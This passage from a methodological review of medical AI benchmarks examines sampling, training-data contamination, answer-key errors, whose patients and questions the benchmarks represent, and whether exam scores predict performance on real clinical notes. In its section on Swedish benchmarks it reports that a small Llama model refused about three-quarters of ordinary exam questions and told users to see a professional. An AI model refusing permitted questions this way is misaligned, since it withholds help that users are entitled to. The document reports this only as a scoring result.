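| emrQA | Physicians searching a patient's record | Find the lines in a note that answer the question | Understanding of clinical notes, including dates and arithmetic |
| MultiMedQA | Professionals, researchers and the public, in no stated proportions | Choose an answer or write one | Clinical knowledge and question answering |

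The broad claims began in the original papers. Pal and colleagues called the Indian exams a "comprehensive evaluation of the professional skills of a medical practitioner", although a multiple-choice exam can't test whether a doctor can examine someone's abdomen. Later writers went further. *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024), a survey, says multiple-choice sets assess "critical thinking and clinical reasoning skills". *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators* classifies MedMCQA as medical diagnosis, but drug names were the largest group (22%) in the sample of answers that Pal and colleagues sorted by type.

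*Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes Med-PaLM 2 as consistently performing at "expert" physician level on exam questions. The claim is limited to exams, but the MedQA paper contains no physician's score that could define the expert level.

### Convenience sampling and its alternatives

Convenience sampling means taking test items from whatever data is easy to get. The alternative is to define a domain, the full range of cases or questions a score should cover, and choose items from it by a stated method. Bean and colleagues distinguish three such methods. Random sampling picks items by chance, targeted sampling deliberately picks them from different parts of the domain, and criterion sampling keeps those that meet set rules.

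Suppose a hospital wants a benchmark for its emergency department. It could list all of last year's visits, group them by diagnosis and draw cases at random from each group in proportion to its size. If 4% of the visits were for pneumonia, about 4% of the items would be pneumonia cases. A model's score would then estimate its accuracy on patients like last year's, with a margin of error that could be calculated. Alaa and colleagues point out that medicine is well equipped for this kind of sampling, because standard coding systems already list diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs, and hospital records show how common each one is.

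Nobody can make the same calculation from a MedMCQA score, because the questions are not a sample of any group of patients. Pal and colleagues removed badly formatted, incomplete and duplicate questions, but this did not make the collection more representative of medical practice.

MedQA and MedMCQA mix real exam questions with mock ones from many places, so they have probably lost whatever balance the exam boards intended. A convenience sample can still be a good one if it uses whole exam papers from a board that balanced its questions thoughtfully.

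### Three audits of benchmark practice

Of the 100 most cited papers that Alaa and colleagues audited, 60% used public exam benchmarks and 40% used hospital data. MedQA was the most common choice, but researchers had not agreed on a standard, and many used datasets made for a single study.

The most cited papers may not be typical. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 761 evaluations in which only 5% used data from real patient care. The two reviews may also have defined hospital data differently, so the true share is uncertain.

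Bean and colleagues examined benchmarks on all subjects. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which a keyword search reduced to 2,189. A language model then screened out unsuitable papers, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. Only 17.1% of these used any random sampling, while 39.3% relied at least partly on convenience sampling.

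Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. Diagnostic reasoning would probably count as contested. A contested concept can still be worth testing if the designers say which definition they are using. The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, but they accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design better captured what users want.

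The percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out medical journals, where clinicians are more likely to publish.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, concentrated on medicine. Their checklist, MedCheck, has 46 criteria that follow a benchmark from its design to its long-term maintenance. They applied it to 56 medical benchmarks and gave each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. A language model read the documents and proposed the scores, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then corrected them. They found that:

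- 28 benchmarks (50%) followed no formal medical standard, such as the International Classification of Diseases
- 37 (66%) were not diverse or representative enough
- 49 (88%) did not address contamination
- 31 (55%) had no clear procedure for auditing the data or having experts review it.

These figures need some care because the reviewers may have been influenced by the language model's first scores. They also used only public documents, so a team that checked for contamination but didn't report it would count as not having checked. The criteria differ in importance too. Adding standard disease codes to every MedQA question wouldn't make the questions more like clinical work, and a benchmark of patients' messages might be useful without codes. The finding on representativeness is more serious, although it's hard to judge whether a sample is representative when its makers haven't named a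 population.

Poor reporting is itself a problem, because outsiders can't check methods that a paper doesn't describe. In a review of 39 medical benchmarks, Gong and colleagues could not fully assess the quality of ten (26%) because the papers left out details of their methods. The reviewers looked for details such as how the designers had sampled the questions and validated the answers.

### How public exams get into training data

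Language models learn from web text, and MedQA's questions were on the web before MedQA existed. Publishing the benchmark put them there again, in files with the answers marked. A developer who collects web pages in bulk can therefore train on test questions without intending to.

Singhal and colleagues looked for overlap between benchmark questions and the text used to train the model underlying Med-PaLM 2. They counted a question as overlapping if a training document contained all of it or at least 512 consecutive characters of it. The overlap was 0.9% for MedQA, 21.4% for MedMCQA and 48% for MMLU's medical genetics questions. The rule probably explains part of the difference, since a 13-word question is much easier to match in full than a long vignette. When they lowered the threshold to 120 characters, MedQA's overlap rose to about 11%.

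Overlap with the training text had little effect on scores. Med-PaLM 2 answered 75.0% of the overlapping MedMCQA questions correctly and 70.5% of the others, so leaving out the overlapping ones would have lowered its score by only about one point. None of the other eight datasets showed a statistically significant difference, but most had few overlapping questions. Singhal and colleagues couldn't establish how often the training text also included the answer. A search for identical text also misses reworded questions, for example on a revision website.

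Developers also openly train models on questions from the same sources. Med-PaLM 2 was trained on the training questions of both MedQA and MedMCQA, and its best MedQA score came from a version tuned on MedQA alone. This teaches the model the style of the exam, though it isn't contamination if the test questions are new to the model. Real exams also repeat questions, so for MedMCQA, Pal and colleagues kept whole exams out of the training set and removed test questions nearly identical to training ones. Jin, Pan and colleagues removed duplicates from MedQA, then divided the questions at random, which can leave similar questions in both the training and test sets.

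Contamination doesn't explain every suspicious result. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of Poland's exams for doctors and dentists. Models should have seen far less of the 2026 edition, but estimated contamination was limited in every edition and not substantially lower for the newest. It also didn't match the drops in score when researchers altered the questions, so something else, perhaps reliance on the multiple-choice format, must account for much of those drops.

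A model that can search the web may find the test questions and their answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) investigates this with 6,803 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and newer medical benchmarks. PubMedQA looks especially vulnerable because many of its questions are the titles of articles whose abstracts give the answer.

Chen and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks the file for exclusion from training data. They also suggest using only material from after a certain date. Neither method helps with exam questions that have been on public websites for years.

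### Wrong answers in the key

Copying, shortening and converting exam questions to plain text can leave them with wrong answers or make them impossible to answer. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives two examples that medical students found while checking benchmarks. In the MedExQA dataset, the answer key lists the ninth cranial nerve as the one associated with chewing, but it is the fifth. A MedQA question about a man with a rare skin disease depends on a figure that the text version leaves out.

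*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes how Google had people recheck MedQA. The raters answered each question and then saw the official answer. If they still rejected it, the researchers recorded a possible error in the answer key. The raters could also report missing information or choose several answers, which would suggest that the question was ambiguous.

When clinicians disagree with a benchmark's answer key, the key may still be correct. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians answered hard MedQA questions without seeing the key. When both disagreed with it, the researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians were mistaken, the key was wrong, or the clinicians' answer was correct in British practice but not in the American practice the exam tests.

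Estimates of PubMedQA's label error rate conflict. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues thought that as few as 1% of the labels might be wrong, because two people would have to make the same mistake. Med-PaLM 2 later answered 81.8% of the test questions correctly, and Singhal and colleagues attributed most of the remaining failures to label errors, which would mean at least 9% of the labels were unreliable. They had an interest in blaming the labels, but their model had also beaten the human score of 78%, so some doubt about the labels is reasonable.

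Automatically generated answers can be much worse. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations such as risk scores. The auditors ran a checking program five times on each of 1,047 test items, and it flagged 279 (26.6%) as likely errors. *ClinicalBench* (2026) began with 400 questions about hospital notes, with reference answers generated by a language model. A review of 120 questions recommended keeping 45 as they were, correcting the answers to 55 and replacing the other 20.

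Errors in the answer key matter most when models score highly. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time scores 95%. A model that scores 98% has probably learned some of the errors, perhaps because the test was in its training data.

### The case for reusing old questions

The main argument for keeping these datasets is that their wide use lets researchers compare new results with old ones. On the US questions in MedQA, for example, the best score rose from 36.7% in 2020 to 86.5% in 2023, and OpenAI's o1-preview later reached 96%. Gong and colleagues add that clinicians immediately understand what passing a licensing exam means.

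The comparison works only if everyone uses the same test, and often they don't. MedQA exists in versions with four and five answer options, so guessing gets 25% on one and 20% on the other. Singhal and colleagues reported MedMCQA results on 4,183 questions, which is the number in its development set, while *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators* used the 6,150 in the test set. *MedCite* (2025) and *SEMA-RAG* (2026) both remove the abstracts from PubMedQA, so the model has to find the evidence itself. This turns a reading test into a search test, which may be more realistic, as *MedCite* claims. Both papers mark the altered version with an asterisk.

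A model's score also depends on how researchers prompt it. Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA when it saw a few example questions first, and 85.4% when it drafted many answers and then refined them. An equally good model tested with the simpler method would look almost six points worse.

Bean and colleagues prefer new datasets to reused ones. They recommend that researchers who adapt an old benchmark explain every change and report results on both versions, which would allow comparison with earlier models.

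## Whose patients and whose questions benchmarks represent

Others can read a benchmark's items and count who appears in them, even if its makers never named a population. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* for 18,707 health questions from six public benchmarks. They call the questions consumer queries because members of the public wrote them or could have written them.

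### Sorting the queries

HealthSearchQA and MashQA contain short questions like those people type into a search engine. MedRedQA contains posts from an online forum where physicians reply, and HealthBench contains simulated conversations with a chatbot. Two more sets, on sleep and fitness, contain invented case studies with readings from Google's Fitbit devices. The researchers, all at Apple, left out 1,327 queries that seemed to come from health professionals.

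Sixteen fields describe each query's context, topic and intent, meaning what the person wants. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 filled in the fields using written definitions. The Fitbit cases have a fixed layout, so a simple rule-based program tagged them instead. Suppose a woman writes that she has lost 5 kg, can't sleep and wants to know what is wrong. The tags would record a single question in everyday language, about her own health, from someone who wants her symptoms checked. She hasn't given her age, so she would count as an adult.

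To check the tags, Rajkomar and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, tag 4,967 HealthBench queries using the same instructions. The two models agreed on 90% of the tags, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77. Two physicians then reviewed 80 queries, half of them chosen because the models had disagreed, and judged about 97% of GPT-5.2's tags for risk, intent and topic to be reasonable.

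This is an easier test than asking physicians to tag the queries themselves, since a doctor might find several tags reasonable for the same question. Both checks used only HealthBench, where half the queries have 16 words or fewer. Forum posts have a median of 150 words and often describe several problems, so they are probably harder to tag. The physicians did not review the age tags. The models agreed on age almost every time, but they followed the same instructions and would have made the same assumption about a person who didn't mention their age.

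### What the six benchmarks contain

Only 4.6% of the queries were about people over 65 and 6.4% about children. Rajkomar and colleagues compare this with how often people see a doctor in the United States, where people aged 65 and over make 550 office visits a year per 100 people and those aged 18 to 44 make 173.

The queries also differed from office visits in purpose. Managing a chronic disease was the aim of 5.5% of queries, while chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits. Preventive care made up 2.7% of queries and 23% of visits. Only new symptoms had about the same share of both, at 24%.

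Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of queries, and text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary, in 0.6%. Self-harm came up in 36 queries and suicidal thoughts in 73, together less than 0.7% of the total. Most of these were forum posts, and only nine of the queries about suicidal thoughts came from HealthBench and the Fitbit sets, although a person in crisis who turns to a chatbot will be conversing with it.

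These totals hide large differences between the benchmarks:

| Share of queries | HealthSearchQA | MashQA | MedRedQA | HealthBench | Fitbit sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | 3,173 | 3,490 | 5,081 | 3,692 | 3,271 |
| About someone 65 or over | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 20.1% |
| About a child | 2.1% | 5.2% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Asking for general information | 83.4% | 68.5% | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
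| Asking about symptoms | 12.0% | 3.0% | 52.3% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Managing a condition | 0.8% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| With laboratory results | 0% | Under 0.1% | 17.7% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Moderate or high risk | 2.5% | 1.4% | 67.7% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Not in English | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18.5% | 0% |

The column for each benchmark is more useful than the total because nobody scores a model on all six as a single test. A high score on HealthSearchQA is mainly evidence of how well a model answers questions about general health information, while the same score on MedRedQA would be evidence of how well it answers worried people who describe their symptoms at length.

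### How far the gaps are real

The finding on age is the least certain. Rajkomar and colleagues assign 89% of the queries to a group they call the "standard adult", but their detailed results label it "adult (age unspecified)". HealthSearchQA's questions have a median length of seven words, so there is little room to mention an age, and an 80-year-old could have typed many of them. The low figure for older people therefore partly reflects how seldom people mention their age.

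Other numbers in the same study still suggest that the gap is real. Of the 861 queries about older people, 659 are Fitbit prompts, whose invented patients all have a stated age. Without the Fitbit sets, the share of queries about older people falls from 4.6% to 1.3%. Forum posters usually give plenty of background, yet only 2.3% of their posts were about someone 65 or over. A question that omits the patient's age can't test whether a model adjusts a dose for an 85-year-old's kidneys.

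The figure for chronic disease has a different problem, which is that each query was counted under one main intent, and questions about medication (9.0% of the total) had their own category. A question from a man with diabetes about the side effects of his tablets could easily be counted there. Together the two categories make up 14.5%, which is still far below 39%, and some of the medication questions will have been about short illnesses.

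Office visits are also a doubtful standard for a chatbot. People go to the doctor for prescriptions, vaccinations and blood-pressure checks that a chatbot can't provide, and they ask a chatbot things they would never book an appointment for. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, analysing more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. Rajkomar and colleagues cite the study but don't compare its mix of questions with theirs. The two studies' categories don't match exactly but allow a rough comparison.

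| Purpose | Six benchmarks | US office visits | Copilot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 29.3% | Not counted | 40.7% |
| Symptoms | 24.2% | 24% | 10.9%, including test results |
| Conditions and medication | 14.5% | 39%, chronic conditions only | 8.0% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% | No separate category |
| Paperwork, insurance and finding care | 2.1% | Not counted | 15.6% |

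By this standard, the benchmarks have enough questions about conditions and medication. Requests to explain laboratory or scan results also seem rarer on Copilot than in the benchmarks. They made up 12.8% of Copilot's symptom category, or about 1.4% of all the health conversations, while 3.5% of benchmark queries asked for an interpretation of a test. The Copilot figure is probably too low, because people may bring up results while asking about something else. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) lists laboratory results and clinical documents among the recurring themes in people's use of Google's Gemini but doesn't give their shares.

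The Copilot data show another gap, in administrative work. More than a seventh of the conversations were about finding a clinic, understanding an insurance policy or filling in medical forms. Some of these may have come from clinicians, since the study excluded business accounts but not professionals using personal ones. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), people send ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages about health insurance every week. The six benchmarks together contain 39 queries on insurance and billing.

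The questions a chatbot gets also depend on who uses it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites survey evidence that younger people ask ChatGPT health questions more often. If older people start using chatbots as much as younger people do, questions about long-term illness will probably become more common. The Copilot study doesn't break down its results by age, so it can't show whether 4.6% is too low for today's users. For a tool that a family doctor will use with patients, office visits remain the better standard.

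Suicidal crises are probably a small share of any chatbot's conversations, so a benchmark that matched real use would include too few to test a model reliably. Even if a model handled all nine queries from HealthBench and the Fitbit sets well, its true failure rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. A benchmark needs to score these cases separately and use what Bean and colleagues call targeted sampling to include many more of them than real use would supply.

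### The comparison with trial reporting

Models may do just as well on the missing questions. Rajkomar and colleagues have not tested this, but they say that nobody can tell whether performance drops where there is no evidence on performance. They point to CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials, under which researchers must report who took part but don't have to prove that a drug works less well in the people they left out. If a trial of a blood-pressure drug enrolled nobody over 70, a doctor can see that from the report and decide how far to trust the result for an 80-year-old.

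The analogy is a good argument for better reporting, but by the same standard the count itself has a weakness. The 3,271 Fitbit prompts come from only 857 case studies, each of which supplied three prompts on sleep or five on fitness, and a trial that counted every participant three or five times would be hard to publish. Excluding the Fitbit prompts raises the share of queries about managing a condition from 5.5% to 6.7%, so the main findings on chronic disease don't depend on them.

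A small share of a large benchmark can still be a useful number of items, so Rajkomar and colleagues go too far in saying that benchmarks provide no evidence on the neglected categories. MedRedQA has 558 queries about managing a condition, enough to estimate a model's accuracy on them to within about four percentage points. Developers could report that score without writing new questions.

The remedy they propose is a query profile, a standard description that would accompany every health benchmark. It has five parts:

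- clinical topics, and the balance between them
- intents, such as deciding how urgent a problem is, learning about a disease or managing one
- richness of context, such as whether the person gives a history
- clinical complexity, including the level of risk
- data, such as laboratory results, vital signs and scans.

Age group and language come under clinical complexity in the published profiles of the six benchmarks. The software that produces the profiles has also been released, so a benchmark's makers don't have to tag thousands of queries by hand. A hospital could run the software on questions from its own patients and look for the benchmark with the closest profile.

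Profiles can be compared only if researchers use the same categories, which they don't yet do. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) sorts health conversations into 21 medical specialties, while the Copilot study uses 12 intents. Even a perfect profile only describes a benchmark's questions. If it showed that few queries were about children, researchers would still have to write more of them and test models on them.

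### One Boston hospital

Benchmarks made from hospital records use data from real patients, but often from a single place. The main source is MIMIC, a family of anonymised databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. MIMIC-III covers patients treated in intensive care between 2001 and 2012, and its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit. Researchers around the world use these databases.

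Unlike the typical patient in a consumer benchmark, many patients in MIMIC are old and seriously ill, with long lists of drugs and laboratory results. People who manage their blood pressure at home and never need emergency care don't appear, and a benchmark built on MIMIC-IV can't test the care of children. Adding a MIMIC benchmark to a set of consumer queries covers more kinds of patient, but still leaves out most of what happens between asking a question at home and being admitted to hospital.

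Even a random sample of one hospital's records represents only that hospital's patients. Suppose researchers draw 1,000 admissions at random from MIMIC and a model gets 80% right. The margin of error is about 2.5 points, but it applies only to that hospital's patients in those years. Benchmarks built from MIMIC also share its peculiarities, such as the abbreviations in its notes, so a model that does well on several of them has still been tested in only one hospital. It may do worse elsewhere, as Epic's sepsis model did.

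### Language and region

About 45% of the Copilot conversations were in English, compared with 96.4% of the benchmark queries. All the non-English benchmark queries came from HealthBench. Disease coverage is also uneven. Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, mostly in poorer countries, but appeared in only 39 and 25 queries respectively, compared with 365 for COVID-19.

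Translating an existing benchmark is the cheapest way to add a language, but it can produce a poor test. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) combines 1,000 translated PubMedQA questions with 535 questions from Swedish doctors' exams and 1,130 on emergency and general medicine. It reports results for 18 models, all since superseded. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on the exam questions and 97.0% on general medicine, but only 40.6% on the translated set, less than it would have scored by always answering yes.

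The translated items average eight words and seem to leave out the abstract, so o3's score on them doesn't show that it couldn't read Swedish research. Moëll and colleagues found that older models scored higher partly because they answered yes more often, and they consider these items the least reliable part of their benchmark.

Scores on the Swedish exam ranged from 87.7% for o3 to 6.4% for a small Llama model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 52.2%. The Llama model refused to answer about three-quarters of the questions and recommended seeing a professional. The scoring program also rejected answers that left out the option letter, so some of the lost points had nothing to do with medicine or Swedish. Measuring how much the use of Swedish lowered scores would require giving the models the same exam in English.

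*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides regional evidence from real conversations. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less.

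The high-risk share was 20.6% in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. Women and men had similar rates except in Nigeria, where 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. These numbers aren't enough to conclude that ChatGPT serves one country or sex worse. The volunteers came from a site for paid online tasks and used different versions of ChatGPT over three years. No clinician checked the ratings, and a long conversation has more chances to contain one bad reply.

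The differences between kinds of question were larger and more consistent. In every country, 40% to 48% of conversations about conditions and care were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those asking for general information. This is some of the missing evidence on whether the mix of questions matters. A model would look much safer on a benchmark like HealthSearchQA, where 83% of the questions ask for general information, than on one made of questions about people's own illnesses. If models differ in which questions they handle well, changing the mix can also reverse their ranking.

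Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then had Gemini score 5,657 of the conversations again with a summary of what each user had revealed about their health in earlier ones. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer did. Scores for fitness advice changed most, because a training plan that suits a healthy adult may be dangerous for someone recovering from surgery. Conversations with users over 35 were about one and a half times as likely to become high-risk as those with users aged 18 to 25, apparently because older users had mentioned more illnesses and medicines. So a question attributed to an adult of unspecified age and health may be easier to answer safely than the same question from a real person.

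People also describe the same illness in different ways. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) tested three small Qwen2.5 models on 300 exam-style cases, each written in three patient voices with the same correct answer. The largest model's best accuracy was 56.3%, but it answered only 40.3% of the cases correctly in all three voices. Even with the most favourable instructions, it got 31.7% of the cases right in one voice and wrong in another. Telling it to ignore the patient's style and background made no significant difference to its accuracy.

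These models are far weaker than current ones, and no physician confirmed that the three versions were medically equivalent. The experiment also lacked a version that changed the wording but kept the voice, so some of the changed answers may reflect the models' general sensitivity to wording. The voices didn't belong to particular social groups, so the results can't show which groups would get worse answers. A benchmark that presents every case in the neutral prose of exam vignettes can't detect whether a model's answers change with the voice.

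## What an exam score shows about a model

Alaa and colleagues concluded from patients' notes at one medical centre that MedQA only weakly predicts how well a model does on real cases, but their figures are more mixed. Most of the models did better on patients who matched the questions they had answered correctly, but the models' total scores did not predict which model would do best on the notes.

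### Matching exam questions to patients

The team took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and looked up the answer's code in a standard medical vocabulary. They then turned to progress notes, which doctors write while treating a patient. They used the code to find about ten notes that mentioned the drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where doctors record what is wrong and what to do about it. They removed the plan from each note and replaced the exam's vignette with the rest, keeping the exam's question and answer options.

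The results cover GPT-4, Llama 3 and five models from a public leaderboard of medical models. All seven are now out of date. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA in this experiment, while *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* reports 95.6% for GPT-5. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini has reached 97.4% on US licensing exam questions.

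The main measure in the experiment is α (alpha), the chance that a model is right about a matched patient given that it answered the exam question correctly:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on MedQA)

The first three columns of figures below are from the experiment, and the last follows from them by arithmetic.

| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on all matched notes | Accuracy on notes after a right MedQA answer (α) | Accuracy on notes after a wrong MedQA answer |
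|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

### What a right answer predicts

Alaa and colleagues compared α with each model's accuracy on all the notes. The difference ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-4 to 14 for Orpomed. They took this to mean that a right answer on the exam adds little information.

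That comparison hides much of the effect, because "all the notes" includes the ones that go with correctly answered questions. It is more informative to compare α with accuracy on the notes that go with wrongly answered questions. If p is a model's accuracy on MedQA, r its accuracy on all the notes and β its accuracy after a wrong answer, then

r = pα + (1 − p)β, so β = (r − pα) / (1 − p).

For Orpomed, pα is 0.49 × 0.38, or about 0.19. Subtracting this from 0.24 and dividing by 0.51 gives 0.11. So Orpomed was right for 38% of the patients when it had answered the exam question correctly, and for about 11% when it hadn't. Five of the seven models had a gap of at least 17 points. The exceptions were Chimera Llama, with about 8 points, and GPT-4, whose 3 points could be due to rounding.

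The formula also shows why α is hard to interpret by itself. Alaa and colleagues expect it to approach 1 when a benchmark has perfect criterion validity, but that requires the notes to be about as easy as the exam. Orpomed was right about only 24% of the notes, so its α could not have exceeded 0.49 even if every one of those successes had followed a right answer on MedQA. For a strong model that gets 95.6% on MedQA, α can't be more than about 4 points above its accuracy on all the notes, however well the questions predict performance on them, because it gets so few questions wrong. Anyone who repeats the experiment with current models should report β as well.

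Even so, a gap between α and β doesn't prove that the exam measures usable knowledge. Some diseases are easy to recognise anywhere, so a model may get both the question and the patients right, and we learn nothing particular about that model from its exam answer. The answer options may also have contributed to the gap. Guessing should get at least 20% right, but four models scored below that on the notes after a wrong exam answer, possibly because they saw the same options again and were drawn to the same wrong one. If so, part of the apparent link between exam and clinic comes from reusing the answer options.

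### Why the ranking changed

The models' total scores rank them differently on the notes than on MedQA. PMY MedLlama came first on MedQA but tied for fourth on the notes, and Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA but first on the notes. The rank correlation between the two lists is about −0.04.

Both results can be true because medical knowledge can improve each model's score without determining which model scores higher. Suppose one model has learned 75 diseases and another 55, and each does better on patients with the diseases it has learned. The first could still score lower on the notes if it handles long documents poorly or declines to answer.

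But seven models are far too few to establish that the rankings are unrelated. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.74, which includes both strong positive and strong negative correlations. At least four of the seven models are versions of Llama, so they aren't independent. GPT-4 also left many of the notes unanswered. The experiment doesn't establish why, and accuracy scoring treats an unanswered note the same as a wrong diagnosis. Leaving GPT-4 out raises the correlation to about 0.12.

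Alaa and colleagues illustrate the mismatch by saying that GPT-4 ranked first on MedQA while Llama 3 did better on the notes. However, their table shows PMY MedLlama ahead of GPT-4 on MedQA. They also list OpenBioLLM among the models they evaluated but give no results for it. These slips don't change the main finding, but they are a reason to treat the study as a proof of concept, which is what Alaa and colleagues call it.

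A larger weakness is that the search looked for notes that mentioned the right drug or disease, whether or not the exam question made sense for that patient. Suppose the question asks which drug would calm the tremor of an overactive thyroid, and the answer is propranolol. The search could return the note of a man who takes propranolol to prevent migraines, and no doctor could answer the question from that note. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a correct answer may not be the best measure of clinical similarity, and suggest that clinicians help define a better one.

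The notes may also have been too easy because they sometimes gave away the answer. The team removed the plan to prevent this, but their description implies that they left in the doctor's assessment, which often names the diagnosis. If models could sometimes copy the answer, it is harder to explain why none of the seven got even half the notes right. Mismatched questions seem at least as likely an explanation as poor clinical ability. Someone would have to read a sample of the pairs to find out, and having doctors answer them would show what score is achievable.

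### Answer options, clutter and kinds of task

Alaa and colleagues suggest that models did worse on the notes because MedQA offers answer options and real practice doesn't. But they report in their appendix that the models were given the options with the notes too. If so, this can't explain the worse results.

In a separate test, however, the team gave GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and two smaller OpenAI models questions with varying numbers of options, and every model's accuracy fell as the number rose. Guessing explains some of this fall. A model that gets 60% of the questions right without guessing and picks at random on the rest would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. A steeper fall than that would suggest that the model had been ruling out weak options instead of working out the diagnosis.

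The team also used a program to pick out medical concepts, such as diseases, drugs, tests and symptoms, in MedQA's vignettes and the hospital's notes. The notes contained many more. Unlike a vignette, a real note may list an old knee operation and six drugs unrelated to the current problem, so MedQA hardly tests whether a model can tell which details matter, a skill doctors need with nearly every patient.

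The team took 100 notes from hospital inpatients and 100 from outpatients, and had a language model assign each note and each MedQA question to one of 15 tasks. Compared with the notes, MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The choice of notes probably exaggerates this difference, because doctors write progress notes about patients already under their care, whose diagnosis they often know. Notes from first visits to an emergency department would have allowed a fairer comparison for diagnosis. The model also gave each note only one label, although a doctor may revise a diagnosis and change a prescription in the same visit.

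Alaa and colleagues blame the clutter for some of the drop in accuracy, and cite *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). Hager's team gave open models of the Llama 2 generation the records of real hospital patients with abdominal pain. The models diagnosed less accurately than doctors, and their answers changed with the amount and order of the information. Those models are several generations old, so the results can't be used to judge current ones.

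Newer models still score much lower on clinical text than on exams. In June 2026, Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* described BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham that uses hospital notes, case reports and consultations. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8%. The exam score would not have predicted the BRIDGE score, but the tasks and scoring differ, so the gap doesn't show that a model loses half its ability on real text.

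### Questions that are hard for people but not for models

Looking at which questions models get wrong can also show what an exam score means. If an exam measures the same ability in models as in people, the questions models get wrong most often should be the ones people find hardest.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared how difficult questions on the Spanish specialty exams were for humans and for models. Their best model configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly. For each of the 828 questions with complete data, they calculated the share of human candidates and the share of the 12 model configurations that answered correctly. The rank correlation between the two shares was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45).

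A correlation below 1 is no surprise, because all 12 configurations answered 668 of the questions correctly and those questions can't be put in any order of difficulty for models. The team therefore worked out what correlation to expect if people and models were on a single scale of ability, with models simply further along it. On such a scale, the models' odds of a right answer are higher than people's by the same factor on every question. Suppose the factor is 20:

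- If 20% of candidates get a question right, their odds are 1 to 4. The models' odds are 5 to 1, so they get it right 83% of the time.
- If 50% of candidates get it right, the models do so 95% of the time.
- If 80% of candidates get it right, the models do so 99% of the time.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated the 12 configurations' answers 2,000 times, assuming that the models do better throughout but that the order of difficulty stays the same. They chose the factor that reproduced the models' actual average. The expected correlation was 0.63, and no simulation produced one as low as 0.40. The simulations also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would get wrong and every configuration would get right, compared with 147 in the real exams.

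So besides being better candidates overall, the models had a particular advantage on many of the questions that people find hard. García-Hidalgo and colleagues say they have ruled out only this simple version of a single scale, and haven't shown that people and models use two separate abilities. Their 12 configurations came from only two companies. Still, the correlation stayed between 0.31 and 0.40 when they changed which configurations they included, and between 0.30 and 0.49 within each exam.

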